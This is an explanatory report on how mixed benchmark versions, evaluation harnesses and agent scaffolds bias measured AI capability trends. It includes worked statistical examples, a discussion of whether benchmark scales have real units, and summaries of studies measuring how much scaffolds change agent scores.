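# How mixed benchmark versions and agent scaffolds distort measured trends in AI capability

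## What is a capability trend dataset, and what lies behind each score in it?

A capability time series is a set of benchmark results for successive AI models, ordered by release date and used to estimate a rate of progress. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items, such as exam questions or programming tasks, with a rule for marking the answers. Analysts usually plot each model as a point, with release date on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. They often fit a line, called a frontier trend, only to the models that set a new best score when they were released. The slope of the line estimates the rate of progress, and extending the line gives a forecast.

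*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, contains one of the best-known forecasts of this kind. METR found that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. Extending that trend, it predicted that in under five years agents would independently do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Individual forecasters build on the same series. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* starts from a model that could complete five-hour tasks about half the time. The historical doubling rate implied tasks of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the forecaster raised the guess to 24 hours in case the recent trend was steeper. As the essay's title indicates, that guess was too low.

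Developers use such trend lines in safety decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a risk threshold for AI that automates AI research, and one way to cross it is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of progress. In April 2026, Anthropic measured how much its own trend had steepened with Claude Mythos Preview. The new slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the old one, depending on where the analysts placed the bend, and the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research. By September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic interpreted the jump as a one-time increase in capability that did not change the pace of progress afterward.

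METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

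Almost any series of capability scores will show an upward trend. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices adjusted for quality, finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models, and notes that nearly any competent measure would pass that check. Estimating the rate of improvement, or a change in that rate, is harder because the data points should differ only in the model, and not in anything else that affects the score.

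### What one score is made of

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic reports 60.9% on it for Claude Mythos 5.1. Behind that figure stand ten trials per task, Anthropic's own coding agent in a stripped-down mode, the maximum level of thinking effort, and a version of the model with relaxed safeguards. Anyone who wants to compare the number with another needs to know eight things about each:

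- Model version: the exact trained weights behind a name. Anthropic released one Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and another in October, and the capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts them more than four points apart.
- Benchmark variant: any subset, version, split or scoring rule that goes by the same benchmark name but is a different test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models.
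- Harness: the software that feeds benchmark items to a model or agent and scores the results. For GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI compared four public harnesses and found four different prompts, with default temperatures (the amount of randomness in the model's word choice) running from 0 to 1.
- Scaffold: the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it prompts, tools, memory and a loop of actions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 the Claude models work inside Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol works inside Codex.
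- Budget: the tokens (word fragments), time and attempts that the evaluator allows. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model at its highest effort level wrote 275 million tokens over one battery of tests, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models.
- Access route: the service through which the evaluator reaches the model, with whatever limits and safeguards it adds. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but blocks more requests in biology and cybersecurity, and it scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.
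- Scoring rule: what counts as success. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic's 5.1 model scored 77.9 with partial credit and 41.7 under strict marking.
- Evaluator: whoever ran the test. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a self-reported score, one produced and published by its developer, of 65% on GPQA Diamond. The independent score that Epoch AI obtained over 16 runs was 55%, give or take 3 points.

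Everything except the model version makes up the setting. Many developers also call the scaffold a harness, which makes published descriptions easy to misread.

Some of these differences matter much less than others. Epoch AI ran one open model on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone can produce on 198 questions. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is about two standard errors. The safeguards are the most likely cause, since the weights, scaffold and effort were the same, but part of the gap may be due to chance.

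Older models could lose far more points because of the harness. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing among four options would average 25%, because Epoch AI's harness gave no marks for answers in the wrong format. That score is fair if the test is meant to include following instructions, but it is too low as a measure of scientific knowledge. A few such scores at the early end of a chart would exaggerate the later improvement.

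### Several attempts, one number

A model can give different answers to the same question on different tries, so an evaluator who repeats a test has to choose how to combine the tries into a score. Single-attempt accuracy, often written pass@1, is the average chance that one try succeeds. Best of k, or pass@k, counts a question as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. A majority vote takes the most common answer among the tries and grades only that answer.

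Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, so its single-attempt accuracy is 60%. Best of five counts the question as correct if any of five tries is correct. The chance that five independent tries all fail is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%, so best of five gives 99%. If the wrong answers all agree with each other, a vote among five needs three correct answers, which happens 68% of the time. For a question with a 30% chance per try, best of five still gives 83%, but the vote gives 16%. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on questions where the model usually makes the same mistake, even though it raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right.

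Real tests mix easy and hard items, and the mixture matters. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares an invented 30-item test with the same split to one on which every item is equally hard.

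| 30 items | Single attempt | Best of 5 | Majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item solved 53% of the time | 53% | 98% | 56% |
| 10 always solved, 10 never, 10 solved 60% of the time | 53% | 66% | 56% |

Two models with the same single-attempt accuracy can therefore differ by 32 points on best of five. Converting one kind of score into the other requires the results for each item, not just the headline number. Best of k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. A programmer with good automatic tests may be able to do this, but a person asking for medical advice usually can't.

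Score labels are easy to misread. Anthropic reports pass@1 "averaged over 16 attempts" for a physics benchmark named CritPT-Corrected. This is still single-attempt accuracy, and the repeats serve to reduce noise. They can't remove all of it. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, Fable 5.1 made ten attempts at each task and the standard error was still between 3.5 and 4.5 points. On two-thirds of those tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test.

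### Three ways to fit a trend

A straight line fits percentages badly because they stop at 0 and 100. The logit, ln(p/(1−p)) for a success rate p, stretches both ends of the scale. It turns 50% into 0, 73% into 1, and 88% into 2. A rise from 50% to 55% is 0.2 logits, while a rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75. The fitted line is logit(p) = a + bt, where t is the release date in years and b is the yearly gain. If b is 1, a series that starts at 50% reaches 73% after one year and 88% after two. A setting offset, the change in a model's score caused by a change of setting, is also measured in logits. The offset between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is 0.21 logits.

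A time horizon expresses an agent's score as a length of time instead of a percentage. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from that duration. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task duration at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish its work in much less than two hours. Over successive models, the horizon H follows H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D), where H₀ is the starting horizon and D is the doubling time, in the same units as t. Long forecasts are very sensitive to D. Over five years, a one-hour horizon grows to about 380 hours if D is seven months and to about 4,100 hours if D is five months.

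An index joins many benchmarks into one scale, because a single benchmark becomes less useful once it saturates, meaning that the best models get close to full marks and the test no longer distinguishes them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built on the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using models that took several tests to link the tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 150. With data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's frontier trend rises 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and 6 points a year for the earlier kind. The reasoning trend is based on thirteen record-setting models and the earlier one on ten.

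An index value depends on the pool of scores used to compute it. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from internal results, and its numbers are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis rescales its composite index whenever it revises the component benchmarks, so *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) does not use the published index as a historical series and instead estimates its own scale from the underlying scores.

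### The model or the system

A series can aim to track the model alone, measuring how much the weights improve while everything around them stays the same. Or it can aim to track the best available system of model plus scaffold, measuring what a capable user could get done at each date with the best tools then available. According to Epoch AI, a deliberately simple standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models, but assessing the frontier of capability requires leading products such as Claude Code.

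Anthropic's own results include comparisons of both models and products. On ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation, Anthropic ran three of its models in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so the scores (87.6%, 86.3% and 85.4%) compare the models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code leads GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex by 18.5 points. Because this compares two products, the scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from the model weights.

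A setting can therefore suit one aim and not the other. If an evaluator keeps one plain scaffold for three years, the series is a reasonable guide to the models but misses what people gained from better tools. If the evaluator switches to the newest product with every release, the series tracks what users could do, but a reader who treats it as a record of the models will credit them with improvements in the scaffold. The right choice of access also depends on the aim. Fable 5.1's score is the relevant one for what the general public can use, while Mythos 5.1's is closer to what the weights can do.

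An agent benchmark cannot measure a model entirely on its own, because it needs some scaffold to run. Epoch AI notes that the choice of scaffold has a larger effect on weaker models, so even a common scaffold does not affect all models equally. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort spent on prompts, tools and budget to bring out a model's best performance. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to pick a suitable scaffold for each model before the main test. This guards against underrating a model that works poorly with one particular tool, but the setup then varies along the series.

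The choice may even affect whether a trend shows acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. However, it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which leaves little statistical power to detect acceleration.

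Few evaluators can keep one setting forever, because tests saturate and scaffolds fall out of use. A bridge run lets them change settings without breaking the series. They run the same model under the old and new settings, and the difference between the two scores is an estimate of that model's setting offset.

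## How can mixed settings bend a fitted trend?

Bridge runs are scarce. When Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appeared with only one scaffold. An analyst who fits a line through such scores is fitting a sum of several quantities:

observed logit = capability at release date + setting offset + model-by-setting interaction + noise

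The measured score, in logits, of a model i released at date tᵢ is yᵢ = c(tᵢ) + sᵢ + dᵢ + eᵢ. Capability, c, is the logit the model would score on average under one chosen reference setting. The offset, s, is the effect of the actual setting on a typical model. The interaction, d, is the extra gain or loss for this particular model in that setting. The noise, e, is chance variation in which tasks were in the test and how the model's attempts turned out.

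Bulut models the logit of an agent's chance of solving an individual task as the model's ability, plus the scaffold's contribution, plus a term for the specific pair of model and scaffold, minus the task's difficulty. Psychologists use similar equations, known as item response theory, to separate the ability of test takers from the difficulty of questions. Dropping the pair term made the fit significantly worse on both benchmarks that Bulut studied, so model and scaffold effects don't simply add up. But the pair term is fairly small. Its standard deviation was 0.31 logits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0.54 on SWE-bench Verified, where the standard deviation between models was 1.29. The pair term also includes run-to-run variation and unrecorded differences in scaffold version or budget, so the true interaction is probably smaller.

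More testing reduces noise but not offsets. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random sources of variance, such as the choice of items and repeated runs, from fixed choices, such as the temperature and the scoring method. Averaging over more items or runs shrinks the random part, but the effect of a fixed choice remains until someone tests under other choices too. Bulut's ability estimates, each based on 500 tasks, had a typical standard error of 0.14 logits. Four times as many tasks would cut that to about 0.07 but leave an offset of 0.6 logits unchanged.

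If each model has only one score, no calculation can separate its capability from its offset. Adding 0.3 to the capability and subtracting 0.3 from the offset gives the same observed score, so the split depends on the analyst's assumptions. In Bulut's model, scaffolds accounted for 38% of the variation in ability across all the SWE-bench runs. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, the share was 14%, with an uncertainty interval from 2% to 39%.

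### How an offset gets into the slope

The usual fitted line minimises the squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is cov(y, t)/var(t), the covariance of score and date divided by the variance of date. If capability rises in a straight line, c(t) = a + bt, substituting the equation for y gives:

fitted slope = b + cov(s, t)/var(t) + cov(d, t)/var(t) + cov(e, t)/var(t)

The noise term is zero on average if the noise is unrelated to release date. The bias from offsets is cov(offset, date)/var(date), which is the slope of a line fitted to the offsets against date. Small offsets that grow over time therefore bias the trend more than large offsets that are unrelated to date, which add no bias.

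Suppose an evaluator uses the same generous scaffold throughout, and it raises every score by 0.6 logits. The covariance is zero, so the slope in logits is right. The level is still higher than under the reference setting, and with progress of one logit a year, the series crosses any threshold about seven months early. The offset is constant only in logits. It raises 50% to 65% but 90% only to 94%, so the slope in percentage points still changes.

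Offsets unrelated to release date leave the slope right on average but make any single estimate less reliable. For five models released at half-year intervals, with noise of 0.2 logits in each score, the standard error of the slope is 0.13 logits a year. If differences in setting add independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the standard error rises to 0.34. An analyst could then easily get a slope of 0.7 or 1.3 when the true value is 1.

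In practice, settings tend to change along with the models. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang et al., 2026) points out that newer models usually run with newer scaffolds, which makes the two effects hard to separate. If the offset rises by g logits a year, the fitted slope is b + g instead of the true slope b. This error is not visible in the scores, because the sum of two linear trends is also linear. Adding more models tested under the same practice makes the estimated slope more precise but does not remove the error.

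The same arithmetic applies to time horizons, with the logarithm of the horizon on the vertical axis. Suppose the models' true horizon doubles every six months, and changes in setting add another half a doubling a year. An unchanged model's measured horizon would then grow by about 41% for each year of newer settings. The measured horizon across the series would double 2.5 times a year, or once every 4.8 months. Over three years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 64 hours at the true rate and to 181 hours at the measured rate.

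The steepness of an agent's success curve determines how many times a given offset in logits doubles the agent's horizon. If each doubling of task length lowers an agent's log-odds of success by 0.6 logits, a scaffold that adds 0.6 logits on every task doubles the agent's horizon.

### A worked example of a false acceleration

Suppose five models are released over two years, and their true capability rises by one logit a year. The evaluator tests the last two with a new scaffold that adds 0.6 logits to their measured capability.

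| Release (years) | True logit | Offset | Observed logit | True score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 38% | 38% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 62% | 75% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 73% | 83% |

The dates differ from their average by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 years, and the squares of these differences add up to 2.5. Multiplying each difference by its offset and adding the results gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.9. Dividing this by 2.5 gives a bias of 0.36 logits a year, so the fitted slope is 1.36 instead of 1.0.

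The slope is 1.0 over the first three models and 1.6 over the last three, so a reader would conclude that progress sped up by 60% around year 1. On the percentage scale, a straight line through all five observed scores rises 30 points a year instead of 23, and the last three models give 33 points a year. True capability reaches 90% after 3.2 years, but extending the line fitted to the observed logits predicts 2.4 years.

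Common checks on the fit would not reveal the error. The distorted line explains 98% of the variance in the observed logits, which correlate with the true logits at 0.99. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) separates model abilities from scaffold effects and reports a correlation of 0.974 between these abilities and those measured with one fixed scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0. This is good evidence that the separation ranks models roughly correctly, but weaker evidence about slopes, because a slope can be off by more than a third even when the correlation is higher than 0.974.

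A one-time change of setting appears as a step if the series continues long enough. In the example, the observed logits rise at 2.2 a year between the third and fourth models, then at the true rate of 1.0 between the fourth and fifth. If later models keep the same scaffold, their slope stays at 1.0, which shows that the apparent bend was a step. Two or three releases are too few to distinguish a step from a lasting change in slope, and a real one-time gain in the models would look the same as a step caused by the scaffold. If evaluators introduce another scaffold before the pattern is clear, the successive steps look like a gradual rise.

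Detecting a real acceleration is hard even without such steps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for the date at which the slope of frontier capability changes most. In the historical data, that date is in April 2024, after which the slope is 1.95 times as steep. Some of those data came from outside sources that generally did not use the same scaffold for different models. On simulated data with no acceleration, the paper's detector gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The researchers recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. A step caused by a change in settings would add to the risk of a false alarm, and unlike noise, it would not average out.

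*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a safety threshold based on the rate of progress in the ECI, and acknowledges that scores may depend on the software around the model and the computing power allowed during the test. It argues that faster progress could justify extra safety measures whatever the cause, because risks such as cyberattacks would also grow faster. This is reasonable if the cause is a better scaffold that people can use, but not if it is an easier benchmark variant or a more lenient scoring rule, either of which could trigger the threshold with no change in what AI can do.

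### When a setting helps some models more than others

An interaction between model and scaffold can put two models in the wrong order even if both use the same scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, one company's agent gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result and GPT-4o one of its worst. Suppose model A is truly 0.3 logits better than model B, or 57% against 50%, and the model-scaffold pair term has the standard deviation of 0.31 that Bulut found on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If the two models' pair terms are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.44, and B would score higher than A in about a quarter of scaffolds. The real risk of a reversal is probably lower, because the pair term includes things other than interaction.

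Using one scaffold for the whole series doesn't guarantee the right slope. Epoch AI has observed that scaffolds matter more for weaker models, so a fixed scaffold could make progress look slower than it is. If an elaborate scaffold adds 0.8 logits to the first model and the gain shrinks steadily to 0.2 for a model released two years later, the gain falls by 0.3 logits per year. A true slope of 1.0 logits per year then appears as 0.7.

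### Why the highest score is usually too high

Frontier trends favour scores with upward errors, and so do charts that take the best published result for each model, whatever the setting.

Suppose several equally good entries have scores with independent, normally distributed errors and the same standard deviation. The highest of four scores will be, on average, about 1.03 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of ten about 1.54. If the standard deviation is 0.3 logits, the highest score overstates the true value by an average of about 0.31 logits with four entries and 0.46 with ten.

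*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the maximum of N independent scores from the same distribution is higher on average than a single score. The distribution need not be normal, as long as it has some spread and a finite average. If F(x) is the chance that one score is no higher than x, the chance that all N scores are no higher than x is F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) when F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, so the maximum is more likely than a single score to exceed x, and its average is higher.

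Real differences between the entries reduce the overstatement. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) shows that they multiply it by √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. If λ is 0.9, about a third of the overstatement remains. Arbuzov also notes that an error which raises every entry equally cannot change the winner. A scaffold that helps all models equally would therefore not change which models hold the record, but a mixture of scaffolds could.

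This biases the slope only if the overstatement changes over time. If each model's best score came from four equally noisy runs, the whole line would be too high but its slope would be right. If the number of runs per model rose from four to ten over two years, with errors of 0.3 logits, the slope would be too steep by about 0.08 logits a year, much less than the 0.36 in the worked example.

Tracking only record scores can also distort a trend, because random error produces records even without progress. If ten equally capable models are released in sequence and their scores have independent errors, the nth model has a 1/n chance of setting a record. The expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.9, so a chart of the frontier would rise although the models had not improved. A very lucky score might also keep a slightly better later model with ordinary luck off the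 frontier.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck in the choice of tasks inflates the top score on real leaderboards. They repeatedly drew small samples of tasks from a benchmark, measured how far the winner's score on each sample exceeded its score on the full set, and scaled the excess to the size of the full benchmark. In their snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries, two leaders tied at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 percentage points. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from about 0.09 to 3.86 points.

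Many individual records are therefore weak evidence of progress, but the effect on a long trend may be small. At a score of 79%, 0.9 points of inflation is about 0.05 logits, less than a tenth of the scaffold effect in the worked example. Xu and colleagues treat each combination of model and scaffold as a single entry, so their estimate includes luck with tasks but not differences in setting. The best score over many scaffolds also includes the scaffolds' real contribution, which is an error only if the series is meant to track models alone.

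### Does the vertical axis have a unit?

The calculations above treat a gain of one logit as the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Some critics argue that no benchmark scale has this property. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) objects to reading slopes and turning points from benchmark charts unless the scores have natural units. Most scores don't, because a typical benchmark is a mixed collection of tasks and the score is the fraction completed. A ten-point gain may reflect a large advance, or just a cluster of similar tasks that became solvable at once.

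The choice of scale can create an apparent acceleration by itself. A series that starts at −3 logits and gains one logit a year scores 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gains are 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 percentage points, so progress seems to speed up and then slow down even though the logits rise at a constant rate. Meng and colleagues found that a single rising ability reproduces most of an apparent shift of progress toward harder tasks in METR's data.

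*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) extends the objection to logits, the ECI and time horizons. An ordinal scale only ranks things. An interval scale also has equal steps, as Celsius does for temperature, and any statement about rates or acceleration requires an interval scale. Lewis accepts that benchmarks are roughly ordinal measures of capability but denies that they are interval measures.

For the ECI, the argument applies to the step that converts scores into capability, which uses the same S-shaped curve as the logit. Epoch AI chose that curve by convention, and others fit about equally well. Lewis cites a comparison in which the S-curve explained 86.4% of the variance in scores and a straight line with cut-off ends explained 86.8%. Lewis considers this a minor problem in practice, because ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order and most reasonable curves would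 give similar results.

The choice between the ECI and time horizons has a much larger effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits the relation horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability in the paper's original units. Its frontier trend is linear in C, at 0.55 units a year, but multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 every year. The same progress is therefore linear or exponential depending on which measure the analyst uses.

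Lizka considers time horizons one of the more natural measures because they are in units of human working time. Lewis replies that hours are a unit of time and that capability may not be proportional to them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this update would have been a greater advance than all earlier AI progress combined, which Lewis finds implausible.

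Lewis also suggests that the acceleration in 2024 might be an artefact in both measures. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly short software actions, and most of the longer tasks come from a different collection. If the longer tasks separate strong agents from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would bend the trend where agents finish the short tasks, and the bend does appear near that point. In the ECI data, benchmarks released from 2024 onward separate models on average about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, because the newer benchmarks may really be sharper and the ECI's statistical model may already allow for that correctly. But if the explanation is right, the agreement between the two measures confirms an acceleration much less than it appears to.

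One reply is that people can build a useful scale by agreement. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) compares the task to the history of measuring length and temperature, where people fixed reference points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, and then defined which operations on the numbers were meaningful. An agreed scale would let analysts compare their slopes, but it would not by itself show that equal steps matter equally for science, work or safety. Lewis also sees thermometry as a hopeful precedent, but thinks AI has few external reference points as dependable as boiling water.

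Several kinds of conclusion do not depend on how the score axis is scaled. Stretching the axis does not change the order of two scores or the date on which a series first passed a fixed score. If one group of models reaches a level nine months after another, the lag is nine months whether scores are expressed in percentages, logits or hours. Speeds can also be compared over the same range. A developer that goes from 30% to 60% in six months has covered that range faster than one that took a year. Slopes keep a precise but narrower meaning, such as the yearly change in the log-odds of solving a particular set of tasks.

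A claim that the frontier has accelerated is more vulnerable. Early and late frontier models cover different parts of the scale, so the claim requires comparing the size of a step near the bottom with one near the top. An analyst can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line by stretching the axis the right way. An acceleration that appears on several plausible scales is more credible than one that appears on only one, provided the measures don't share the same weakness.

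Mixed settings remain a problem despite the scale objection. A change of scaffold can alter the order of scores and the dates at which they cross thresholds, neither of which would change through rescaling alone. In the worked example, the model from year 1.5 scores 75% with the new scaffold, while the better model from year 2 would score 73% with the old one. The older model therefore ranks higher on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. A bridge run would reveal the cause without anyone having to decide how much progress a logit represents.

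## How much does the scaffold change an agent's score?

The most direct way to measure a scaffold's effect is to run the same models on the same tasks through several scaffolds. Testing every combination of model and scaffold shows the average score difference between two scaffolds and how much that difference varies between models. Agent runs are expensive, so these experiments tend to be small, and the larger ones have gaps or technical faults that affect the results.

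### How large are the differences?

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace preregistered the study, meaning that the hypotheses and the analysis plan were public before the data existed. Five models answered 139 questions, 53 from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from Level 2, three times with each scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. The scaffolds were:

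- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-Actor-Rater: the model takes three roles in turn. The planner proposes steps, the actor carries them out, and the rater accepts the answer or asks for more work.
- Planner-then-executor: the model writes a complete plan without tools, then follows it in a fresh session with tools.

| GAIA Level 2, % correct | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
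|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

A different model scores highest under each scaffold. However, these percentages leave out 242 attempts that failed because Anthropic's service had begun to return an error code that its own programming library could not read. All 242 were by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Without them, the gap between Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds is 28 points (95% interval 21 to 36). Counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points (7 to 22) and puts GPT-5.5 in the lead under Planner-Actor-Rater.

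The true gap for Opus is probably between the two figures. Counting the affected attempts as wrong lowers the scaffolds' scores because of a bug in a library, but leaving them out may make the scores too high. The bug arose in attempts long enough for the agent software to have deleted earlier steps, and those attempts were probably at harder tasks.

ReAct also had a different web tool and no text editor, so comparisons with it can't separate the effect of the loop's structure from the effect of the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools. Haiku 4.5 scored 26 points higher (17 to 36) with Planner-Actor-Rater than with the other planning scaffold, and Gemini scored 11 points lower (4 to 19). The other three models showed no clear difference between the two.

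Chance alone produces a gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds, because that gap can't be negative. GPT-5.5's gap at Level 2 was 6 points, and no difference between two scaffolds was distinguishable from zero. Given the width of the confidence intervals for those differences, three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 points.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences. The researchers used a corrected, 39-task version of CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent must rerun the code of a published paper and report a result. They ran three of the models they tested in three scaffolds each, once per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with 95% intervals.

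| Model | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90 (76–96) | 82 (67–91) | 82 (67–91) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92 (80–97) | 82 (67–91) | 100 (91–100) |
| GPT-5.4 | 95 (83–99) | 85 (70–93) | 51 (36–66) |

Claude Code and Codex CLI are the developers' own scaffolds, OpenCode is a general open-source scaffold, and CORE-Agent comes from the benchmark's research group. CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored 44 points higher with Codex CLI than with CORE-Agent at the same medium reasoning effort, a difference far too large to be chance. Opus 4.6 scored eight points higher with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code, but that could be chance. The difference comes from three tasks, and if the two scaffolds were equally good, three tasks on which their results differed would all favour the same scaffold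 a quarter of the time. This comparison is also less controlled, because Opus 4.6 had extra reasoning switched on only in Claude Code.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a small experiment can suggest a large effect. It tested three models on τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. Each model ran once on each of 15 retail tasks with each of the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark.

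| Average reward | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's reward was 0.267 lower with ReAct than with tool-calling, a difference of four tasks. It did better with tool-calling on six tasks and with ReAct on two. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur 29% of the time. When the team repeated Sonnet 4.6's tool-calling run without changing anything, the reward rose from 0.733 to 0.867, an increase half as large as the largest scaffold effect in the table.

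The more persuasive evidence is that ReAct came last for all three models. If the four scaffolds were equally good and the models' results were independent, the same scaffold would come last for all three only one time in 16. The results are not fully independent, because the models attempted the same 15 tasks, so Zhang and colleagues present the numbers as estimates rather than as a hypothesis test.

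Changing the scaffold thus shifts scores by anywhere from an undetectable amount to more than 40 points, depending on the model, the benchmark and the scaffolds compared. Elsewhere, Epoch AI found sizeable differences on SWE-bench Verified, while METR found no clear gain from Claude Code or Codex.

### Are stronger models less sensitive?

If scaffolds matter more for weaker models, as Epoch AI has observed, scaffold effects should shrink as models improve. Starace preregistered this prediction, expecting the frontier models to show smaller gaps between scaffolds than the mid-tier ones.

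With the spoiled attempts excluded, the Claude models behaved as predicted at Level 1, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive. Starace also fitted a logistic regression to the individual attempts and rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all models equally (p < 0.0001), however the failures were treated. With the spoiled attempts excluded, the planning scaffolds raised Opus's log-odds of success by 1.2 and 1.3 over ReAct, and most of the other models gained less, which is the opposite of the predicted pattern.

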